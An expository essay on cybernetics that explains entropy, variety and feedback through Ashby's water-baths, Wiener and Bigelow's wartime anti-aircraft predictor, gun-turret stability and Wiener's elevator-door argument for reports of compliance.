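# Control as reduction of uncertainty: the cybernetic case for communication and feedback

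## Entropy, variety and feedback: the ideas the argument uses

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It took shape in the 1940s, when a group of mathematicians, engineers and physiologists came to think that one account would fit both a ship's steering engine and a hand reaching for a pencil. In each, information about the remaining error drives the next movement. The central claim of cybernetics is that controlling a system means reducing the range of states it may end up in. Without control, there are many such states, and the person who depends on the system cannot tell which one will occur. Control requires communication because news of a disturbance, or of the result so far, has to reach the controller and change what the controller does.

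During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on predicting the flight of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. They concluded that control engineering and communication engineering were a single subject, because both deal with messages, whatever carries them. Wiener (1948) described this work in *Cybernetics* and named the field after the Greek word for steersman. Wiener (1950) presented the ideas to general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, at first as a protest against organisations in which all orders come from above, and in the revised edition of 1954 as a consequence of modern physics.

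Claude Shannon (1916–2001), an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, supplied the measure of uncertainty. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) sets aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineer and considers only that each message is selected from a set of possible messages. The designer of a telegraph line does not know which message will be sent, so the line must be able to carry any of them.

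W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House in Gloucester. According to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, he had arrived at his own version of feedback by 1940 and built the Homeostat to demonstrate it in 1947. The machine had four linked electrical units that could settle into a pattern of currents resistant to outside disturbance. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby rebuilt the theory using counting and school algebra, and derived the law of requisite variety, which sets a limit on every regulator.

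### Gibbs and the set of possible worlds

Wiener started from the work of the American physicist Willard Gibbs. In Newtonian physics, as Wiener describes it, the whole future follows strictly from the whole past. But nobody has ever measured the starting positions and speeds of anything exactly, so a physicist knows only a range of starting conditions that fit the measurements, and a prediction has to cover the whole range. Gibbs therefore considered every world that could be the answer to a limited set of questions, and asked how probable a given answer was among them. On this view, entropy is a property of a set of possible worlds and of the question that picks it out, not of the outside world as such.

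Each world in Gibbs's set still obeyed Newton's laws, so the uncertainty came from the physicist's limited knowledge. Wiener held that later physics had made chance part of nature itself, though he acknowledged that Einstein still disagreed. The argument about control depends only on the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge. Even if a room were completely deterministic, its temperature tomorrow would be uncertain to anyone with an ordinary thermometer and no knowledge of the weather.

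The amount of uncertainty therefore depends on the observer. Ashby describes a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. An observer close by can distinguish 8 × 8 = 64 combinations. A distant observer who cannot tell one arm from the other can distinguish only 36, because "left up, right down" looks the same as "left down, right up". In another of Ashby's examples, a guest sees his friend's dog run to a corner and cringe as a car goes past. The guest cannot explain the behaviour, but the friend could have predicted it because he knows that a car ran over the dog six months earlier.

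The information in a message also depends on the set of messages that could have been sent. For example, two soldiers are taken prisoner in different countries, and each man's wife receives the message "I am well". One country lets prisoners choose between "I am well", "I am slightly ill" and "I am seriously ill". The other allows only "I am well", so the message means only that the man is alive. The wives receive the same words, but the first learns more because her husband could have sent a different message. A message that is the only one possible carries no information, and Wiener remarks that the most efficient course is then to send none.

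### Variety, entropy and information in bits

Ashby's basic measure is variety, the number N of states that the observer can distinguish, or its logarithm to base 2:

V = log₂ N

The unit is the bit, which is one choice between two equally likely alternatives. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits. The logarithm is useful because it turns multiplication into addition, which matches how people think about capacity. Shannon points out that two punched cards should hold twice as much as one, although together they have the square of one card's number of states. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart but not their sex, and his wife can tell their sex but not their breed. He distinguishes 3 bits, she distinguishes 1, and together they distinguish 4 bits, or sixteen classes of chick.

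Counting states treats a rare state like a common one. Shannon's entropy corrects for this by weighting each state x by its probability p(x):

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

In this formula, −log₂ p(x) is large for an improbable state and small for a probable one, and H is its average. Ashby applies the formula to British traffic lights, which cycle through red, red with yellow, green, and yellow. A motorist who arrives at a random moment finds these with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.08, 0.42 and 0.08. The variety is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, but the entropy is only 1.63 bits because the motorist usually finds red or green. Entropy is highest, at log₂ N, when all N states are equally likely. Variety is therefore an upper bound on entropy, which is useful when the probabilities are unknown.

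Shannon measures the information a source produces by its entropy, while Wiener defines the amount of information as the negative of entropy, a degree of organisation. Ashby attributed the difference in sign to how each man did the calculation, since both were measuring the uncertainty that a message removes. Wiener subtracted the sum Σ p log p before the message from the sum after it, so if the sum rises from −20 to −3, the gain is 17. Shannon dealt with messages that arrive with certainty, for which the final sum is zero and the gain is the initial sum with its sign reversed. Ashby was much more cautious about thermodynamic entropy, and warned that a slight change of assumptions could turn a true statement about its relation to Shannon's entropy into an absurd one.

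Most messages and most instruments remove only part of the uncertainty. Let X be the state of a system and M a reading of it. The conditional entropy H(X|M) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once one has the reading, and the mutual information I(X;M) is the part that has gone:

H(X|M) = H(X,M) − H(M)

I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M)

H(X,M) is the entropy of the state and the reading together. Ashby takes a numerical example from Shannon. A telegraph line carries 0s and 1s in equal numbers, and one per cent of the symbols arrive wrong. The four combinations of symbol sent and symbol received have probabilities 0.495, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.495, which gives H(X,M) = 1.081 bits. The received symbols alone have H(M) = 1 bit. So 0.081 bits of uncertainty remain about each symbol sent, and the line delivers 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits per symbol, about eight per cent less than it would without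 errors.

The percentage of errors does not measure how much information a line carries, as Ashby shows with an example. If the line is cut and the person at the far end tosses a coin for each symbol, he will get half of them right but receive no information, so H(X|M) is a full bit and I(X;M) is zero. Likewise, a controller whose instrument is right half the time, between two equally likely states, is no better off than one with no instrument.

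The same arithmetic applies to regulation. Suppose an unregulated water-bath is equally likely to stand at any of the eight whole-degree temperatures from 33 to 40. Its entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With a regulator, the bath stands at 36 degrees half the time and at 37 the other half. The entropy is now log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the regulator has removed 2 bits. If the bath instead stood at 37 degrees nine-tenths of the time and at 36 for the rest, its variety would still be 1 bit, but its entropy would be 0.47 bits and the regulator would have removed about 2.5.

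A thermometer can yield the same figures as the regulator without regulating anything. Suppose its scale is so coarse that it distinguishes only four pairs of neighbouring temperatures. Each reading narrows eight possibilities to two, so H(X|M) is 1 bit and I(X;M) is 2 bits, yet the bath still varies across all eight temperatures. The thermometer changed what an observer knows about the present state, whereas the regulator changed which states occur. The two effects are easy to confuse because the subtraction is the same. According to the cybernetic thesis, they are connected because a regulator that works by counteraction must receive information to narrow the range of states that occur.

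### The two water-baths

Ashby imagines choosing between two models of water-bath. He tests each for a day against similar disturbances of heat and cold, then compares the temperature records. He can work out something of what reached the bath from model A's record but nothing from model B's, so he buys model B. By the same reasoning, he says an automatic pilot is good if the passengers cannot tell whether the air outside is gusty, and an air-conditioner is failing if someone behind drawn blinds can feel that the day is getting hotter.

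Here D stands for the disturbance, R for the regulator, and E for the outcome, the quantity to be kept within limits (Ashby's "essential variable"). C is the person or device that sets the target outcome for R. Regulation means holding E steady despite D, and control means making E follow C. Ashby links the two by arguing that if R can hold the bath at any temperature on the dial whatever D does, then whoever turns the dial has complete control of the temperature.

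In these terms, Ashby's test is that I(D;E), the information the outcome carries about the disturbance, should be close to zero. A bath at a constant temperature passes, because E cannot carry more information than its own entropy, and a constant has zero entropy. But a bath whose temperature drifted at random, independently of the heat and cold outside, would also pass, though it would be useless. Ashby's comparison works because only the disturbances move either needle. Low entropy isn't enough either, since a bath stuck at boiling point has zero entropy. Ashby requires a regulator to keep the temperature within close limits that someone wants, and entropy measures only how close the limits are.

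The thesis that control depends on information is consistent with Ashby's praise for a bath that blocks it, once we specify who is uncertain and about what. The owner of model B is surer of the water's temperature than the owner of model A, but knows less about the draughts in the room. The information has to go to the regulator, which stands between the draughts and the water.

### Shells, fencers and music boxes

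A passive block can reduce uncertainty without communication. A tortoise's shell, for example, reduces a great variety of bites and blows to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside, without any information about what is coming. Ashby puts tree bark, the seal's blubber and the human skull in the same class. The claim that reducing uncertainty takes communication must therefore be restricted to regulators that act.

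Ashby's example of an active regulator is a fencer in a deadly duel who wears no armour and relies on parrying. He has to gather information about his opponent in every way he can, especially by watching him closely. If he succeeds, his blood volume and the other essential variables, on which his life depends, end the day much as if there had been no duel. A great deal of information has reached his eyes and muscles, but none of it has reached those variables.

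Action is also possible without information. Wiener describes the little figures that dance on top of a music box. The mechanism sends a message to the figures, but nothing they have done affects what they do next. Engineers call this open loop, meaning that the action follows a plan with no report of the system's state or performance. The figures are fully predictable without feedback as long as nothing interferes with them, but if one stuck, the drum would keep turning as before.

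Wiener contrasts the music box with a kitten batting at a swinging spool. When the spool swings to the left, the kitten catches it with its left paw, while nerve endings in its joints, muscles and tendons signal where the paw actually is. Wiener defines feedback as control of a machine by its "actual performance rather than its expected performance". A driver who finds the car swerving to the right steers left, so he can handle a light Austin or a heavy truck without learning separate habits for each. He does not need to know in advance how far a given turn of the wheel will take the vehicle, because he can correct the error he sees on the road.

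Feedback can also add to the variation that a regulator is meant to remove. Wiener notes that if a ship's steering engine corrects too abruptly, the rudder overshoots, the next correction makes it overshoot further the other way, and the mechanism may oscillate until it breaks down. Whether feedback helps depends on how the controller responds to it and how late it arrives.

The driver responds to a swerve that has already happened, while the fencer, at his best, responds to a thrust before it lands, using information about the disturbance rather than its result. By Wiener's definition, only the driver's correction is feedback, though the fencer also feels where his own blade is. Both need a channel. Ashby defines a channel purely by behaviour, so one exists wherever the state at one point can determine the state at another, even if no one can find a physical connection. For example, a speaker's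 brain monitors the vocal cords partly through the air and the ear, a route that an anatomist looking for nerves in the neck would miss. A channel's capacity is the greatest rate at which it can carry information reliably. In Shannon's example, a noiseless teletype with 32 symbols carries up to 5 bits per symbol, so at ten symbols a second it can carry at most 50 bits a second.

Anyone who claims that feedback has brought something under control, whether a gun or a national economy, therefore needs to say who was uncertain about the system, which quantity they were uncertain about, which channel carried the information that reduced the uncertainty, and by how many bits it fell. Ashby covers only the first two in his account of the water-baths. He compared the records without explaining how model B sensed the heat and cold, and he did not quantify the difference.

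## The anti-aircraft gun: predicting the target and correcting the gun

An anti-aircraft gunner in 1940 did not know where the aircraft would be when his shell reached it, or exactly how far his heavy gun would turn on command. Wiener and Bigelow spent two years trying to forecast the aircraft's position and produced little that an army could use. Feedback deals much better with uncertainty about the gun, and feedback is the idea they carried into cybernetics.

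### Where the aircraft will be

Galison (1994), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, places the project in the context of the German air raids on Britain, which killed 448 civilians on 7 September 1940 alone. That month Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who was in charge of American war research (Najafi and Galison, 2003, an interview also titled *The Ontology of the Enemy*). Bush had founded the National Defense Research Committee, which paid for weapons research. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering, dates the committee's contract with Wiener for a general theory of prediction to 1 December 1940.

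Aircraft had become fast enough to fly at a considerable fraction of a shell's speed, so the gunner had to aim at the place where the shell and the plane would meet. A heavy shell might take 20 seconds to arrive, and a plane flying at 100 metres a second covers two kilometres in that time.

The simplest forecast multiplies the plane's velocity by the shell's time of flight. Wiener's final report to the committee, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942), explains why this is unreliable. Tracking instruments and their operators make errors, and no pilot can fly perfectly straight through moving air. Small errors grow with the time of flight. If the gunner misjudges the plane's speed by 2 metres a second, his forecast is 40 metres out after 20 seconds. That is enough to miss, because Wiener counted a burst as a hit only if it came within 40 yards (about 37 metres).

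A plane's past path carries some information about its future path because limits on the plane and the pilot rule out many paths. A sudden turn at high speed would knock the pilot unconscious and might break up the plane. The control surfaces change the plane's position only indirectly, by changing its acceleration and so its velocity. A frightened pilot also tends to fall back on his training. Wiener thought the gunner would have little chance if a pilot could dodge as freely and cunningly as a good poker player bets.

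Wiener first tested a predicting network on Bush's differential analyzer, a machine for solving equations that describe change. The network forecast straight stretches of a course well but overshot enormously at corners. Changes that made it steadier also made its forecasts cruder. The best compromise depended on how aircraft flew, so Wiener turned to statistics.

### How many bits a forecast removes

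Wiener treated the flight path as a time series, a sequence of measurements over time, and assumed it came from a set of possible paths with stable statistics. This applies Gibbs's set of possible worlds to aircraft tracks. The main statistic was autocorrelation, which measures how closely related readings are when taken a given number of seconds apart. The Russian mathematician Kolmogorov had developed essentially the same method somewhat earlier, but Wiener learned of it only when his own work was well under way.

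Wiener defined the best forecast as the one with the smallest mean square error. To find this error, one squares the distance between the forecast and actual positions at each moment and takes the average. A simple case shows how the method works. Suppose that a plane's sideways deviation from a straight course averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. Let ρ be the correlation between the deviation now and the deviation some seconds later, and let the forecast be a times the present deviation. The mean square error is then

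σ²(1 − 2aρ + a²)

This is smallest when a = ρ, which leaves an error with a standard deviation of

σ√(1 − ρ²)

So the weaker the correlation, the closer the best forecast lies to the average course. If the deviations follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the information that the present reading gives about the later one is

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

This is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the standard deviation has fallen. Halving the standard deviation, for example, removes one bit.

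Suppose the standard deviation is 100 metres and the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 every second. The correlation is then 0.9² = 0.81 two seconds ahead and 0.35 ten seconds ahead. The last column below gives the chance that the plane will be within 40 yards of the forecast, counting only sideways error.

| Seconds ahead | Correlation | Remaining standard deviation | Uncertainty removed | Chance of being within 40 yards |
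|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | – | 100 m | 0 bits | 29% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 59 m | 0.77 bits | 47% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 94 m | 0.09 bits | 30% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 99 m | 0.01 bits | 29% |

A more elaborate formula would not help here, because in a series of this kind the earlier readings do not improve a prediction made from the latest one. Wiener hoped that real tracks would have more structure, so that a weighted combination of past readings would give a better prediction.

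Wiener also knew that mean square error was a poor substitute for counting hits. It gives most weight to the largest errors, but he wrote that a shell that bursts 100 yards away is as thoroughly wasted as one that bursts a mile away. It also improves when a typical error falls from 20 yards to 15, although a shell at either distance is a hit. The committee's fire-control division thought he had overstated the first point, and cited British calculations in which some of the rounds that did vital damage burst more than 400 feet from the target. Wiener kept the criterion because he could not find a manageable way to minimise misses directly.

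### Flights 303 and 304

Bigelow built an apparatus that produced artificial flight tracks. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot. He could not do this accurately, because his control set the second spot's velocity rather than its position and was designed to give a false feel. The resulting curves looked something like an aircraft's track. A circuit adjusted to the autocorrelation of earlier runs then predicted new ones.

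In July 1942 the two men demonstrated the predictor to members of the committee's fire-control section. According to Mindell, the Bell Laboratories engineer George Stibitz said it made him feel as if his mind were being read. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who headed the section, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle". The operator's habits at a difficult task were regular enough for the circuit to predict. The demonstration did not show that a plane's movements were as regular over the flight time of a heavy shell, and the section asked for evidence from real flights.

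The Anti-Aircraft Board at Camp Davis in North Carolina supplied recordings of two flights, numbered 303 and 304. Wiener used ten seconds of past track to forecast the position 20 seconds ahead, with weights that he calculated from flight 303. For comparison he used a "memory-point" method, which draws a straight line from the plane's position ten seconds ago through its present position and extends it. If Xₙ is one coordinate of the present position, the forecast is

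Xₙ + 2(Xₙ − Xₙ₋₁₀) = 3Xₙ − 2Xₙ₋₁₀

Doubling a plane's movement over the last ten seconds gives its expected movement over the next twenty. Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories was developing a predictor based on this idea.

In January 1943 Wiener sent Weaver a second set of results. He now compared a line drawn from a fixed starting point, a line drawn from a point ten seconds back, and the fixed-point line with a statistical correction for errors across the course. The table gives the number of hits in both sets of tests.

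| Report | Method | Flight 303 | Flight 304 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1942 | Statistical forecast | 43 | 48 | 91 |
| December 1942 | Line from ten seconds back | 41 | 53 | 94 |
| January 1943 | Line from a fixed starting point | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| January 1943 | Line from ten seconds back | 22 | 55 | 77 |
| January 1943 | Fixed-point line with statistical correction | 23 | 49 | 72 |

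The ten-second line scored 41 hits on flight 303 in December but only 22 in January, so the counts are comparable only within each report. Differences of two or five hits are too small to rank the methods, especially because errors one second apart are closely related. The tests show only that the statistical method had no large advantage over the ten-second line.

The December figures also support Wiener's doubts about mean square error. On flight 303, the statistical forecast had the smaller mean square error and was closer to the plane 67% of the time, but it scored only two more hits than the other method. Its largest improvements came early in the flight, when both methods made very large errors. On flight 304, for which Wiener had not calculated the weights, its mean square error was still slightly smaller, but it scored five fewer hits.

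Wiener could easily devise a statistical method that improved the score on either flight, but he could not find one that improved both. Such a method depends on statistics that stay much the same from one flight to the next, and two flights were too few to show whether they do. He thought a design would need records of tens of flights, and probably hundreds.

### Why the army did not get a predictor

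Wiener considered three explanations for the poor result: bad tracking, the restriction to ten seconds of past track, and the plane's opportunity to change course during the shell's flight. He was convinced that the last mattered most. The January test supports him, because by then he had removed the ten-second restriction and the statistical method still did no better than the simple line. If the plane's future movements depend mostly on gusts and decisions that have not yet happened, a longer record of its past cannot supply the missing information.

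He concluded that existing equipment was much closer to the best possible performance than he had expected, and that further work on heavy guns should concentrate on faster production and simpler use. He also thought it pointless to predict deliberate evasion at heights of 10,000 feet or more. The statistical method would probably have shown its advantage at shorter ranges, but there it had to compete with light automatic guns firing tracer shells. The visible trail of these shells gives the gunner feedback on his aim, so he can correct his next shots, while the crew of a heavy gun cannot alter a shell's course during its 20 seconds in the air.

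Weaver's section had its own reasons for ending the project. Mindell notes that the theory assumed a very long record of the target, though a gun crew might track it for only a few seconds, and that the predictor needed a complicated electrical network. Bode's rival predictor was far simpler and performed almost as well. By November 1942 even Bigelow thought the method had no practical application to fire control at that time. The project ended in January 1943.

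Mindell finds the decision odd because Wiener's two contracts had cost only a little over $30,000, less than a third of one per cent of the fire-control budget. He suggests that Wiener's politics, Jewish background or dislike of secrecy may have counted against him, but acknowledges that no surviving document confirms this. Wiener's reports are enough to explain why the committee did not build the predictor. They explain less well why it did not fund the longer study of flight records that he recommended, though he had said that the benefits would come too late to matter in the war.

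The theory was more successful than the apparatus. Wiener had set it out in a restricted report early in 1942, and engineers used it to remove noise from signals, which does not require predicting what a pilot will do. It became a basis for post-war work on estimation and control. When a missile researcher asked for a copy of the report after the war, Wiener refused on moral grounds.

### The cold gun

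A gun is easier to control than an enemy aircraft because its crew can measure its position and correct it. In his chapter on feedback in *Cybernetics*, Wiener uses a gun turret as an example of a machine with a changing load. The turret's friction depends on the stiffness of the grease, which depends on the temperature. A gunner who does not know the state of the grease cannot predict how far a given order will turn the gun.

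Suppose the gun turns through a fraction A of the angle ordered, where A may be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0. If the controller orders a turn of 100 points in open loop, the gun may stop anywhere between 50 and 100 points, a spread of 50.

Now let an instrument report the gun's actual position E, and let the controller drive the motor with 20 times the remaining error. This multiplier is called the gain. The gun comes to rest where

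E = 20A(100 − E)

and therefore

E = 100 × 20A / (1 + 20A)

The gun stops at 90.9 with the stiffest grease (A = 0.5) and at 95.2 with the thinnest (A = 1.0). Feedback has narrowed the spread from 50 points to about 4.3, and log₂(50/4.3) is roughly 3.5 bits. This figure compares variety rather than entropy, and it does not depend on how precisely the observer reads the scale, provided he reads both ranges with the same precision.

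The gun always stops a little short because the motor pushes only while some error remains. But the shortfall is now nearly constant, so the controller can allow for it. If he orders 107 points when he wants 100, the gun will stop between about 97 and 102.

The instrument does not measure the grease or the temperature, but the controller can correct most of their effect, just as a driver can adjust when changing from a light car to a heavy truck. By Wiener's general formula, if the gain is λ, a small percentage change in A alters the result by only 1/(1 + λA) of that percentage. In this example, a 1% change in the gun's response changes its final position by between 1/21 and 1/11 of 1%.

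Wiener also describes a method for measuring the load itself, called control by informative feedback. A driver on an icy road gives the steering wheel a series of small, quick turns, too slight to cause a serious skid, and judges from the car's response how slippery the road is. An engineer could do the same by adding a weak, rapid signal to the orders that drive a machine and adjusting the controls according to the machine's response. The method should suit a gun turret, because the grease does not change much during a few swings. It works only if the response to small, rapid movements is a reliable guide to the response to large, slow ones.

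### When correction makes the error grow

The calculation for the cold gun assumes that the gun settles at its resting position. It may not do so if the controller corrects too strongly or acts on old reports. Suppose that the gun points 1 degree to the right of its target, and that the controller keeps pushing it left until he learns that it has passed the target. By then it has moved 2.5 degrees and points 1.5 degrees to the left. If every correction is 2.5 times the error that prompted it, the errors run

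1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.4, ...

After ten corrections the gun is 58 degrees off target. In general, a correction of c times the error leaves 1 − c times the error, so the error shrinks toward zero only if c is between 0 and 2.

If the controller initially knows only the range within which the gun's error lies, each of these corrections makes that range 1.5 times as wide, which adds log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits, of uncertainty. A correction of 1.5 times the error would also overshoot, but it would halve the range and remove one bit. The instrument may be equally accurate in both cases, so accurate information does not guarantee control.

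Engineers had met this problem in steam engines. James Watt's governor has two balls that swing outwards as the engine speeds up, partly closing the steam valve. In "On Governors" (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell analysed when a small disturbance to an engine's speed would die away rather than grow into wider and wider swings. Wiener regarded this as the first significant paper on feedback mechanisms, and had it in mind when he chose the name "cybernetics", which comes from the same Greek word as "governor".

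In the same chapter, Wiener works out how much feedback different machines can tolerate. The answer depends on how the machine's response is delayed:

- If the machine has one simple lag, so that it starts moving at once but approaches its final position gradually, any amount of feedback is stable.
- If the response passes through three equal lags in succession, the gain around the loop must stay below 8. The book prints this limit as 1/8, but Wiener's own criterion gives the reciprocal.
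- If the machine does nothing for a fixed time and then responds fully, the gain must stay below 1. A gain of 1.5 produces the same growing sequence as the example above.

The loop gain in the cold-gun example is 20A, which lies between 10 and 20. A gun with a single lag would therefore settle as calculated, but one with three equal lags would swing back and forth more and more widely. To keep the three-lag gun stable at every temperature, the controller's gain would have to fall from 20 to less than 8. At that limit the spread is about 9 points and feedback removes about 2.5 bits of uncertainty, about one bit less than in the single-lag gun with a gain of 20.

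Sometimes a controller needs another measurement rather than a different gain. Wiener takes an example from the engineer LeRoy MacColl, in which a gyrocompass steers a ship. If the ship's heading error sets how fast the rudder turns, no amount of feedback from the compass will make the steering stable. The remedy is to feed back the rudder's angle as well, so that the steering engine stops turning the rudder once its angle is proportional to the heading error.

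### From gun crews to the nervous system

Men usually pointed the guns, and another man flew the target, so Wiener and Bigelow had to consider how people control their own movements. They suspected that people too use the remaining error to guide the next movement. If so, too much feedback should make a person's movements oscillate like an overcorrected gun. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness had this effect. He immediately named purpose tremor, a well-known condition often associated with injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. A patient who reaches for a cigarette swings his hand past it, then too far back, and so on, though his hand is steady at rest.

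Wiener contrasts this patient with one whose spinal cord has been damaged by syphilis and no longer carries signals from his joints, muscles and tendons. His muscles are strong, but he has to watch his legs as he walks, and he falls if blindfolded. He has lost a channel of communication, whereas the patient with the tremor still receives the signals but seems to respond to them out of proportion. Both disorders fit the feedback theory well, but the resemblance between a tremor and an unstable machine does not by itself prove that they have the same cause.

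Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published the argument in 1943 as "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology". Teleology explains things by their goals, and many scientists distrusted it because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. The three men used the word for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, which reduces error. In such behaviour, the error at each moment causes the next movement, and the goal is only the standard against which the system measures that error.

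A duck hunter tries to reduce the distance between his aim and the place where he expects the duck to be, which Wiener called anticipatory feedback. The hunter can correct his gun very accurately and still miss, because feedback on the gun doesn't improve his prediction of where the duck will be.

### How much cybernetics owed to the gun

Asaro says the predictor never worked very well, but that designing it led the team to recognise the importance of feedback. He notes that many people date the birth of cybernetics to the 1943 paper. In his memoirs, Wiener goes further, claiming credit for bringing the whole theory of automatic control into communication engineering. Mindell disputes this, and argues that historians such as Steve Heims and Galison have also paid too much attention to Wiener and too little to the engineers around him.

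The dates support Mindell. In May 1941 Harold Hazen, an engineer working with the committee, wrote to Weaver that they should study the human being as a servo, meaning a device that uses feedback to follow an order. According to Mindell, Wiener first mentioned the operator as part of a feedback loop in the spring of 1942. That May, E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories analysed a man tracking a target as a negative feedback system, with his eye and brain detecting the error and his muscles amplifying it. Ferrell warned that the wrong timing around the loop would make the tracking jerky. Mindell still credits Wiener with an inspired statement of ideas already widespread in control engineering, and with extending them to biology and society.

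In Galison's account, which emphasises the enemy, Wiener designed the predictor to characterise a pilot's zigzagging flight. Najafi and Galison add that its success depended partly on the kind of enemy Wiener imagined. This emphasis fits the project's early aims better than its final tests, which concerned planes on roughly straight and level courses. By January 1943 Wiener had given up on predicting deliberate evasion by high-flying aircraft, though not on feedback.

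Ashby had come to the idea independently of the war project, by asking how a mechanism could adapt as living things do, and Asaro lists Schmidt and Sommerhoff as other independent discoverers. The gun project brought Wiener, Bigelow and Rosenblueth together over a practical problem in which machines and people had to correct the same error.

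## The elevator door: why an order to a machine needs a report back

A gun crew in cold weather could not tell from an order how far the gun would turn, so they needed an instrument to report where it had stopped. In the first chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in the edition of 1954, Wiener extends this reasoning to every order, whether it goes to a person or to a machine. His argument has five steps:

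1. An order is a message. It is in the imperative mood, but it travels in the same way as a statement of fact.
2. Messages lose organisation on the way. An order generally arrives less clear than it left, and never clearer.
3. The machine that receives the order varies, and so do its surroundings. Grease stiffens, switches freeze, and something holds up an elevator.
4. The same order can therefore lead to different results, and the sender cannot tell from the order alone which of them has occurred.
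5. So the sender can count on the order only if a message comes back to show what the machine has done. Wiener calls this the signal of compliance.

The second and third steps describe separate sources of uncertainty, with different remedies. A sender can counter noise on the line by adding redundancy, for example by repeating the order. Shannon proved that enough redundancy makes errors as rare as the sender likes, without any return message, provided that the message rate stays below the channel's capacity. But a frozen switch will not move, however clearly the order arrives. The case for a report back therefore rests mainly on the third step.

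### An empty shaft

Wiener imagines an elevator whose outer door opens because the orders already given should have brought the car to that floor. If something has detained the car, the passenger may step into an empty shaft. The remedy is to release the door only when the car is there.

Suppose that the car is late on 1% of calls. At the moment when it should have arrived, the uncertainty about whether it is at the door is

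H(X) = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.081 bits

This is the same calculation as for Shannon's telegraph line with 1% of its symbols wrong. If we add a sensor that detects the car and errs once in 10,000 readings, whether or not the car is present, a million calls would on average divide as follows.

| | Sensor reports the car | Sensor reports no car |
|---|---|---|
| Car at the door | 989,901 | 99 |
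| Car delayed | 1 | 9,999 |

The uncertainty that remains after a reading, H(X|M), is about 0.0008 bits, so the sensor removes 99% of the initial uncertainty. In a million calls, the door opens on an empty shaft 10,000 times if the order alone releases it, but only once if the sensor does. However, the sensor also keeps the door shut 99 times when the car has arrived.

The figure of 0.081 bits looks small for such a dangerous elevator because entropy measures how uncertain an event is, regardless of how harmful it is, so a fatal fall counts the same as a short wait. About 97% of the uncertainty that remains after the sensor is added concerns the harmless case, in which the sensor reports no car and the door stays shut.

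The sensor makes the door safer only if its reading reaches the lock, because the car is still late as often as before. If the reading only lit a lamp in the engineer's office, the engineer would gain the same 0.08 bits, but the door would still open on an empty shaft once in a hundred calls. The calculation also assumes that the sensor's errors are independent of the delays. If a power cut stopped the car and froze the sensor on "present", the sensor would fail exactly when the passenger needed it, so a careful designer makes the door stay locked when no signal arrives.

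### When no report is needed

The figures on the music box need no sensor to report their positions. Wiener puts the probability that they will diverge from their pattern at nil, so a report would carry zero bits.

Wiener says that a machine needs information about the results of its own action if it is "subject to a varied external environment". His gun example adds variation inside the mechanism. With both kinds of variation included, the thesis is that an order needs a report back when the machine or its surroundings vary in ways that change the result, and the sender cannot otherwise foresee or prevent the change.

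The amount of variation that is acceptable depends on how serious an error would be. Better machinery can sometimes improve safety more than feedback does. If a car were late only once in ten million calls, a door released by the order alone would be ten times safer than the door with the sensor in the example above.

A machine can also sense its surroundings without receiving feedback. Wiener mentions the automatic doors at Pennsylvania Station in New York, which opened when a passenger interrupted a beam of light. The interrupted beam signals that someone is coming, but in Wiener's description nothing signals that the door has opened. This works because the passenger can see whether the door has opened and stop if it hasn't. The elevator is more dangerous because its passenger takes the open door as the sign that the car has come.

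### One theory for people and machines

Wiener concludes from his account of orders that the theory of control is "a chapter in the theory of messages". A person who gives an order is aware of the order going out and the signal of compliance coming back. It makes little difference to him whether the signal has passed through a machine or another person.

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener describes a railway signalman who sets switches and signals with levers. A switch may freeze in place or snow may bend a signal arm, so each switch and signal is connected to a telltale, an indicator in the signal tower that shows its actual position. At the Panama Canal, telltales show whether the towing locomotives, sluices and gates have carried out their orders. Without them, Wiener writes, the lock master might assume that a locomotive had stopped and send a battleship into the gates.

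Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to the whole programme in the cybernetics entry of his online notebooks, drafted in the 1990s. He argued that control works quite differently in animals and machines, and that neither resembles control in society. The features they share, such as the need for an information channel, are very general, and many fields already take them for granted. He added that animals also have control without feedback.

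Wiener had conceded part of this objection by acknowledging that organisms and machines differ in detail, both from each other and within each class, and he wanted a common language for describing them. Shalizi's last point counts against any claim that all control is feedback, but not against the conditional thesis, which allows for a controller that foresees the disturbance. In 2021 Shalizi withdrew another part of the objection. He now thought he had been too optimistic in believing that people already understood the need for a working feedback channel wherever the idea was useful.

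The gun example is a stronger reason to doubt that control is only a branch of communication. A controller with an accurate instrument can still push too hard and make the gun swing more and more widely. The theory of messages covers what the controller needs to know, but the right size and timing of the response depend on the machine.

### Sent, received or carried out

Wiener calls the signalman's telltale the mechanical equivalent of a naval custom in which a subordinate repeats each order back to his superior. The comparison is loose, because repeating an order shows that the subordinate has heard and understood it, while the telltale shows that the switch has moved.

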